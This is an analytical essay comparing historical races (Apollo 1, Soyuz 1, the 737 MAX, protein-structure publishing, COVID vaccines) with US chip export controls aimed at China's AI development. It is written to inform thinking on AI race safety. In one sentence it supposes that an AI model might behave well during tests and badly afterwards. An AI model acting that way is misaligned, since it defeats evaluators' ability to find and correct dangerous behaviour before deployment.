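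### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to land people on the Moon, and President Kennedy had promised to do it by the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 capsule when a fire killed them. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't open it against the rising pressure. NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

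NASA's own review board never identified the spark that started the fire, but it criticised the vulnerable wiring, the flammable material in the cabin and the lack of preparation for an emergency. Senators then learned that in 1965 the director of the Apollo programme had complained to the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, about delays and poor workmanship. The Senate's space committee nevertheless concluded that those problems hadn't caused the fire.

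The Moon race probably contributed to the poor workmanship, but it doesn't explain the most dangerous choice, the use of pure oxygen. NASA had flown all its earlier crews in pure oxygen to keep the spacecraft light and simple, and years of success had made the practice seem safe.

The Soviet accident three months later is more closely connected to racing. All three attempts to fly the new Soyuz craft without a crew had failed. One craft destroyed itself during descent, one burned on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole in it and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. Soviet officials launched Vladimir Komarov on 23 April 1967 without first completing a successful uncrewed flight. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

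A state commission traced the accident to the parachute system, but the government kept the details from the public for many years. Engineers found the same flaw in a second Soyuz, which officials had planned to launch with three more men the next day but held back because Komarov's craft was already in trouble. Soviet leaders had reason to feel behind, because the Americans had flown ten crews in the two years since the last Soviet one. They also wanted a triumph for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, so they might have hurried even without the race. Many historians distrust the source of a popular story that engineers listed 203 faults before the launch and Yuri Gagarin tried to take Komarov's place.

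Both countries then stopped flying crews while they repaired their spacecraft, and both resumed in October 1968. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. It still reached the Moon in July 1969. The delay did little to set NASA back in the race, partly because the Soviet Union had paused at almost the same time, without any agreement between them.

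### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX came out of a race between Boeing and Airbus, whose governments also fought over subsidies. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down.

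Boeing cut several safety steps. A fault in a single sensor could set off the MCAS software, and the company removed references to MCAS from the material it gave pilots. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

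*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the report's five themes. The committee wrote that Boeing faced "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo, as quoted in The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*.

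Democratic staff wrote the report, so it isn't neutral. Indonesian investigators also found that maintenance workers and the crew made errors in the first crash. But of all the accidents here, investigators tied this one most closely to a competitor. Boeing chose to update an old aircraft because Airbus had moved first, and it played down MCAS because treating it as a major change might have meant more training and made the aircraft harder to sell.

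Racing alone was not enough to cause the crashes, though. Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo has had no comparable disaster. Airbus started first, with an airframe that sat higher off the ground and had more room for large engines. Boeing followed and had to keep up with a less suitable design. In the racing models too, a competitor that is slightly behind is strongly tempted to give up safety.

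The FAA should have caught the problem, but Boeing employees did part of the agency's work. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls this practice nearly universal among aircraft makers. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly until after the second crash. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the House committee took as proof that the rules were inadequate.

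### Races to publish protein structures

A handful of accidents is too few to show how often racing lowers quality. The best statistical evidence that competition makes careful people cut corners comes from Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025). It examines thousands of small races among structural biologists to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional shape.

The field is unusually well suited to such a study because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They measured each project's "potential" by predicting how often other researchers would cite the structure, using what scientists knew about the protein beforehand, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile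 of potential with projects at the 10th.

High-potential projects were about four percentage points more likely to end in a race between two teams, from a base of around 6%. Scientists also finished them sooner and did them worse:

| Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential projects against low-potential ones | About 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, beyond the difference found in less competitive groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
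| Biologists told to expect a rival, against those told not to | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations puts a typical high-potential structure below roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

The effect shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein accounted for each protein's size and complexity, which could make important proteins harder to work on. They also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to map as many proteins as possible and who publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Quality fell with potential in these groups too, but much less steeply. Subtracting their decline, as in the table's second row, leaves about 60% of the original gap as the probable effect of competition.

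The last row comes from an experiment in which Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that another team was probably working on the same thing and others that nobody was. The first group planned to finish in about a third less time but to skip only a few checks. Surveys of more than 8,000 scientists in other fields gave similar results.

One result is less convincing, because Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between structures that were in a known race and those that weren't. They argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, most of whom never appear in the data. That is plausible, but it means the main result depends on potential being a good stand-in for fear of competition.

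Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, find that the team that publishes second receives 21% fewer citations. If a loss of that size is enough to make scientists rush, a company or government that expects the loser to get nothing could be under much more pressure to do the same.

The study is a poor guide to how much a race would reduce safety, because haste may affect science and safety differently. Errors in a protein structure make it a worse product, but an AI model can be an excellent product and still be dangerous. Scientists who rush also rarely endanger themselves or others, so they have less reason to be careful than an engineer whose mistake could kill people.

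Scientists can also repair their mistakes. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can correct many faults after release, but not an unrecoverable disaster. Anyone can check a structure's quality in the archive, but no comparable score exists for the safety of an AI model.

### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

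The vaccine race of 2020 put firms and governments under more pressure than any of the earlier cases. Thousands of people were dying every day, the first successful company stood to earn billions, and political leaders wanted credit. The crucial safety step was the large trial, which gives tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo to show whether the vaccine works and to reveal side effects that a smaller trial would miss.

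Russia registered its Covid-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before its large trial had begun. President Putin announced the approval himself. The vaccine was named Sputnik V, after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the Americans into space. China had also started giving vaccines to soldiers and some workers before its trials were complete.

American regulators were under pressure to follow. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted that companies monitor at least half the participants in a large trial for two months after their last dose. Trump called the rule a "political hit job". Nine vaccine makers had already promised not to seek approval without results from a large trial, so none had to fear that another would apply without them. Pfizer and BioNTech tested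 their vaccine on more than 43,000 people. Britain authorised it on 2 December and the United States on 11 December.

Safety concerns also led to pauses in trials and vaccinations. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September when a participant fell ill, and the American trial didn't resume for almost seven weeks. After the rollout began, American regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of six cases of a rare blood clot after nearly seven million doses.

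Russia gained very little time, because making the doses took months anyway. Its mass vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December, three days before Britain's. Interim results from about 20,000 people, published in February 2021, put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%. But outside scientists questioned the data, Brazil's regulator at first refused to import the vaccine, and polls early that year found that most Russians didn't want it. By not waiting for a proper trial of Sputnik V, the Russian government risked the public's health. This didn't end in disaster, but the government lost some of the trust that a proper trial would have earned.

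In this case, racing clearly caused one country to drop a safety step, while others in a similar race kept it. Western governments instead saved time by paying for factories and ordering hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that manufacturing could go on during the trials. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose money, but patients would not have received a bad product.

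More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying by early December, and some of them might have lived if regulators had accepted less evidence instead of waiting for the trials. The FDA judged that a faulty vaccine, or one that people refused, would be worse than waiting.

### Whether these cases are typical

Several races ended without a disaster comparable to the famous accidents, so a list that begins with those accidents will make racing look deadlier than it was. The Human Genome Project and the company Celera raced to read human DNA and announced rough drafts together in 2000. The drafts had many gaps but harmed no one, and the public project released a much better version in 2003. As with protein structures, racing lowered quality somewhat at first, and others later fixed the problems.

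The United States and the Soviet Union had very different safety records in their race to build nuclear submarines. In 1961 a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling, and eight sailors who had helped to repair it died within weeks. Other Soviet reactor accidents followed, while the US Navy says it has never had one. Admiral Hyman Rickover's office controlled the design of the American reactors and the training of their operators for three decades, and he was notorious for refusing to compromise with shipbuilders.

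Some successes were also lucky. In 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on only the second crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would get there first. If the engine had failed in lunar orbit, the crew would have died, and people would now cite Apollo 8 as a standard example of the dangers of racing.

Organisations without a rival have disasters too. Managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, more than sixteen years after the Moon race ended. To measure the effect of racing on accidents, we would need to compare similar projects with and without a rival. Hill and Stein came close to such a comparison for protein structures, but no one has done it for dangerous technologies. The historical cases can show how racing leads organisations to skip a safety step and what sometimes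 prevents this, but not how likely either is.

### What separated the safer races

Four conditions might explain why some racers kept their safety steps: a regulator who could refuse approval, failures that people could see before they did widespread harm, liability for damage, and harm that fell on the racer itself.

| Case | Independent regulator | Warning before wide use | Liability | Harm to the racer |
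|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | No | Weak | Little | Lost both reactors |
| Apollo 1 | No | Fire on the ground, before any flight | Little | Lost a crew and 21 months |
| Soyuz 1 | No | Three failed tests, ignored | Little | Lost a pilot and 18 months |
| 737 MAX | Yes, but dependent on Boeing | Missed | Heavy | Lost billions of dollars |
| Western COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Large trials | Mostly waived in the United States | Failure would have cost sales and trust |
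| Sputnik V | No | Small trial only | Unclear | Lost trust |

The regulator seems to matter most. The FDA could keep a vaccine off the market and was willing to displease a president, while the FAA had similar powers but left too much of the checking to the company. American AI companies face no regulator like the FDA, since no official has to approve a model before release. China's checks on chatbots come closer, but they mainly cover political content. Sputnik V is also a warning about state projects, because the Russian government developed the vaccine, invested in it and approved it.

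Visible failures helped only when someone was willing to act on them. NASA found the weaknesses of its capsule before flying a crew in one, and the vaccine trials exposed problems while few people were at risk. Soviet officials saw three tests fail and launched anyway. Frontier AI has had visible failures, and the break-ins of 2026 led companies to pause some of their work. But nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe that has never happened in the way that vaccine researchers can count infections in two groups. Unlike a parachute, a model might also behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

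The threat of lawsuits only partly explains how companies treated safety in earlier races. Boeing knew that crashes would lead to enormous claims, and it took the risk. Vaccine makers completed their trials even though the American government had shielded them from most lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent for AI companies, at least against disasters that would cause more damage than the companies could pay for.

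The prospect of harm to the racer didn't prevent the accidents either. The crashes led to the grounding of Boeing's best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing didn't want that, just as NASA didn't want to lose its astronauts. People in a hurry tend to underestimate a danger until it has hurt them, so the harm mostly led to repairs afterwards. An AI company also has much to lose from an accident, but if the first serious one is beyond repair, it won't get a second chance as NASA did.

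States are more likely than firms to lose these protections. A military programme can hide its failures and appoint its own investigators, as Britain did after Windscale. Unlike vaccine makers, the developers of a secret AI project for an army would not have to convince an outside regulator or a public that could refuse the product.

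## Denying chips and models to a rival

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI partly by refusing to sell it the best chips, the machines that make them and sometimes access to American models. Officials usually defend these export controls as a way to win the race or to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons. Some people who worry about AI safety defend them because they think a country with a long lead has time to be careful. Their argument holds only if the controls lengthen the lead, the leader spends the extra time on safety, and China doesn't respond by racing harder.

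### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. A chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Slower chips can also need one if they pack a lot of computing into a small area.

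The exporter then applies for the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this with case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips don't. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders. It can send China at most half as many chips as it has shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

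BIS also checks who will use the chips. Under the October 2023 changes, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence anywhere in the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by ordering chips for a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

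American export controls still apply after a chip has left the country. A distributor in Malaysia may need permission from Washington to resell an Nvidia server abroad, or to pass it to another company in Malaysia. The new rule easing the treatment of the H200 covers only chips that come directly from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through America on their way to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that on the day of the rule, Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips as they pass through. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share as an import duty.

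People who break these rules risk fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, but only if BIS catches them. Both parties think the agency has too few experts, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. It can also lack support from senior officials. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and American officials suspected it of passing some to China, which it denies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*,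 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but Commerce had not.

### From 2022 to 2026

American policy has changed direction several times since the first controls:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Nvidia designs slower versions that it can still sell. |
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover those versions as well. Nvidia designs the weaker H20. |
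| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world and to the most advanced closed models. |
| April–August 2025 | Trump blocks the H20 in April, allows it again in July and agrees in August to take 15% of the revenue. In May his administration stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule. |
| November 2025 | During a trade truce, the US suspends for a year a rule that extended its blacklists to companies' affiliates. |
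| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. |
| January 2026 | The H200 rule takes effect. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts rental of chips overseas and shipments to Southeast Asia. Commerce blacklists Megaspeed. |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders clear three bills on chips and chipmaking tools for the annual defence bill. |

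The decision to allow H200 sales to China has had less effect than one might expect from the argument about it. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

### How chips reach China anyway

Some chips reach China by smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blames the length of the supply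 chain, saying that the chips come from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after it couldn't get access for some inspections, though Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated the 2024 number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In the most prominent prosecution so far, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times.

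Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is easier than smuggling and until recently seemed legal. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import.

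The November 2026 rule tries to stop this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 758 H200s or five racks of Blackwell chips. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the violation.

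The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies that run data centres there are exempt. Existing data centres have 90 days to get licences for certain arrangements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries soon after the rule took effect (EconoTimes, *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026).

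Chinese companies can still rent useful amounts of computing power. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are roughly as fast as the H200 for this purpose. A cluster just under the new threshold could do the same work in about five months. Such a cluster would be too small to train a new frontier model, but it would allow a great deal of research. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't left the country.

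A court might also overturn part of the rule. For years BIS told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law to cover remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. BIS now claims that existing rules have forbidden some of these rentals since 2023.

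Nvidia also got around the controls by making slower chips for China. The 2022 rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia reduced that speed in the H800 and left the rest of the chip almost unchanged. The later H20 does far fewer calculations per second, but its fast memory makes it good for running models that answer users' questions. A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design a chip just below it, and BIS needs time to notice and respond. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026.

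Distillation means training a model on the answers of a rival's model, which doesn't involve moving chips. The developer still needs chips, but it avoids much of the costly trial and error behind the original. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", which China denies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. AI companies can close such accounts, but they can't make a model useful to millions of strangers without showing them its answers. The only sure defence is to keep the best models private, but a company that did so would give up most of its revenue.

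### The bills in Congress

Four bills would close some of these gaps and put more of the policy into law, so that a president couldn't easily trade it away. The table gives their status on 4 December 2026:

| Bill | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access | Cleared for the defence bill |
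| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restricts chipmaking tools from allied countries, by negotiation first and then by American controls on foreign companies | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House, but not among the three bills cleared |

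Congress hadn't yet voted on the final defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The details could still change. Lau and colleagues describe a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would make the ban permanent, but a few days later Eastland reported the 18-month minimum. As introduced, the Act would instead have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

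The Match Act has become milder. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current one will let them ask for permission. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. In the week of the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside America to use its tracking software.

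### Controls on models

Governments have begun to restrict models as well as chips. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has repealed most of it. But in June 2026 the administration temporarily banned Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the new practice a de facto licensing system, in which American officials decide who may use which models.

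According to MacCarthy, China is moving towards a similar system. It wants its developers to keep their most capable models closed and offer them only to approved users. Each government fears that the other could use its models for cyberattacks. American AI companies officially exclude users in China, but many Chinese researchers reach their models through foreign proxies. Chinese authorities long tolerated this, then told people to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged security flaws.

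The US Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems. A wider ban would hurt American businesses. MacCarthy cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Restricting a model can improve safety more directly than restricting a chip. If only approved users have access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, fewer people can misuse it. China's plan would also stop its companies from releasing such a model to everyone, which no American chip control can do. But outside researchers could no longer download China's best models and test them for dangers. MacCarthy proposes that both countries admit any model that passes common tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

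### Whether the controls lengthen the lead

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in model quality. It has about five times China's computing capacity. If China's 15% share of world capacity counts only chips inside China, and Chinese companies get a quarter of their computing power from abroad, they use about 20% of the world's capacity.

China is also making more of its own chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source. Even if he is right, Commerce approved more American chips (880,000) than Huawei shipped in those six months. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them, China's computing power would have increased substantially.

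The lead in models is much shorter, perhaps the three to six months that Späth estimates for open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the leading American models at its release in 2026, according to The Straits Times. Newer American models have since pulled ahead. In September 2026, the best American model scored 58 on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3 scored 44.

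We can't tell from these figures what the controls achieved, because we don't know how good Chinese models would be without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent them abroad, which they wouldn't do if domestic ones were just as good. The controls on chipmaking tools have probably had the most lasting effect, since China still can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and has to make its best chips with older ones.

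The controls have therefore probably lengthened the American lead in the best models, but by months rather than years. They may have done more to limit how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve. These limits could matter more in future if AI systems do most of the research, because a laboratory with more chips could run more of them.

### What America would do with a longer lead

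American officials who support the controls rarely promise to use the lead for safety. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by saying that America had to win the race to preserve its "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump has refused to slow AI development because he thinks America is ahead. Senator Elizabeth Warren is a partial exception, since she wants to restrain AI development and supports the three bills. But she defends the bills as a way to keep American technology from the Chinese military, not to gain time for safety.

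Heads of AI companies have come closer to promising this. Dario Amodei repeated his call for tighter chip controls in the same essay where he proposed slowing the frontier. Anthropic's policy on pausing depends on whether it has a significant lead, so a bigger lead could directly change what the company does. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have also supported a collective slowdown.

American AI companies can't slow down just because America is ahead. Chip controls hold back Moonshot and DeepSeek without widening the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company whose Chinese rival is a year behind and whose American rival is a month behind has a lead of one month.

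The American government would have to slow its leading companies together to turn the national lead into safety, and the White House Accord doesn't limit how fast they can go. Tighter controls without such a limit could make American companies race harder, because in Gan's model a head start is worth more when followers take longer to catch up.

The premise that the leader would use its lead for safety is therefore the weakest of the three. It could quickly become true if a serious accident frightened the government into ordering a slowdown, which a longer lead over China would make easier to defend. For now, the controls give the leader the option of slowing down, but the people in charge say they don't intend to use it.

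### Whether China races harder

Huang's main argument for selling to China is that the controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set standards. He argues that Chinese developers would depend on America if they used Nvidia's chips and software. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for Nvidia's research, and that smuggling shows that controls leak but not that stricter ones would work.

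The growth in Huawei's shipments supports this argument, but China set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese AI companies more than the aims of their government. Before 2022, these companies had little reason to accept a slower chip with unfamiliar software. The controls made them Huawei customers, and their orders helped pay for better chips.

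Pressure from their own government, as well as the American ban, seems to be driving Chinese companies to Huawei. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. None of the approved H200s had shipped by May 2026, although American conditions may also have caused delays. Chinese laboratories want Nvidia's chips, but their government wants them to use domestic ones, so selling more chips now would probably not end China's effort to replace them. The controls may still have contributed to that effort by convincing Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers.

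The argument about research money is weaker. Nvidia's $2.4 billion from China in one quarter is tiny beside its total revenue of $96.2 billion the quarter before. The company can pay for its research without China, at least while the investment boom lasts.

A Townhall article compares the chip controls with a law its author voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as exempt from those rules. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Europe already had companies that could build good satellites. China has no equal to ASML or Nvidia yet and will need much longer to create one. If the satellite law is any guide, chip controls will encourage China to develop substitutes, at a pace that depends on the controls on chipmaking tools.

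Washington has also tried to stop Huawei from using its home market as a base for exports. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning may deter international companies, but Chinese companies already under American restrictions have less to lose by ignoring it.

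China is trying to replace American chips, but there is no public evidence that its laboratories have reduced safety testing because of the controls, though they publish too little for anyone to be sure. The controls also haven't prevented all cooperation. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", but Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen the same week.

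The export controls have sped up the development of China's chip industry without clearly making its AI labs more reckless. That development still matters for safety because each Chinese chip that replaces an American one leaves the US government with less to offer or withhold later.

### The Western controls on the Soviet bloc

The longest experiment with this kind of policy was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its European allies created it in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, and lasted until 1994. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. Any exception for a sale on the civilian list needed the consent of all the other members. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to impose penalties.

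CoCom members broke with American policy when they wanted the trade more than America did. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions that CoCom applied to China, and other members followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to ban European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The ban went beyond anything the allies had agreed to. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies against him, and he withdrew the sanctions within months.

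Companies also cheated without their governments' knowledge. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools for making submarine propellers. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines much quieter. The sale became public only in 1987, after the machines were in use.

The controls were also expensive for the United States. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies estimated that the American economy had lost about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of national security controls. The losses included sales to allied countries, where buyers avoided American suppliers because of the paperwork.

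CoCom's effect is clearest in computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and it began producing the copies in the early 1970s. Western experts in the 1980s commonly thought that Soviet computers were five to ten years behind. The Soviet system itself caused part of this gap, because planners rewarded factories for quantity and engineers had few customers to please. Copying also tied Soviet designers to machines that the West was already replacing. Distillation may hold Chinese developers back in a similar way, but they also do original research and sell in a competitive market.

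Allied governments could resist the Match Act, as European governments resisted Reagan's pipeline sanctions in 1982. They did so even though their manufacturers relied on American turbine parts, much as ASML relies on American parts today. Their trade with the Soviet Union was also small compared with ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue. But Washington needs the cooperation of far fewer countries now, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chipmaking tools, while CoCom had to police thousands of ordinary products.

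CoCom didn't slow the nuclear arms race. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s and reached about 40,000 warheads in 1986, because a country can build many warheads with second-rate computers. From the 1970s, the Pentagon used the American lead in electronics to develop stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons rather than to slow down.

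## Whether mutual dependence through trade restrains rivals

Export controls are meant to restrain a rival by restricting trade with it. A much older theory holds that trade itself restrains rivals, because countries that trade with each other have too much to lose by fighting. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that a modern country couldn't profit from conquest, since war would destroy the credit and commerce that made the conquered territory valuable. He claimed only that war would be futile, though people often remember him for predicting, four years before the First World War, that it had become impossible.

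### The statistical evidence

Political scientists test the theory by checking, year by year, whether pairs of countries that trade more have fewer "militarised disputes", which range from a threat of force to full war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, found that such pairs did have fewer disputes between 1950 and 1985. They measured a country's dependence as its trade with the other country divided by its own GDP. For each pair they used the figure for the less dependent country, since it has less to lose by starting a fight.

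Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found the opposite, that pairs of countries with extensive trade ties had more disputes. Her period and her measure of dependence both differed from Oneal and Russett's. She divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade instead of its GDP, so a country that trades little overall can look heavily dependent on a partner by her measure and hardly dependent by theirs.

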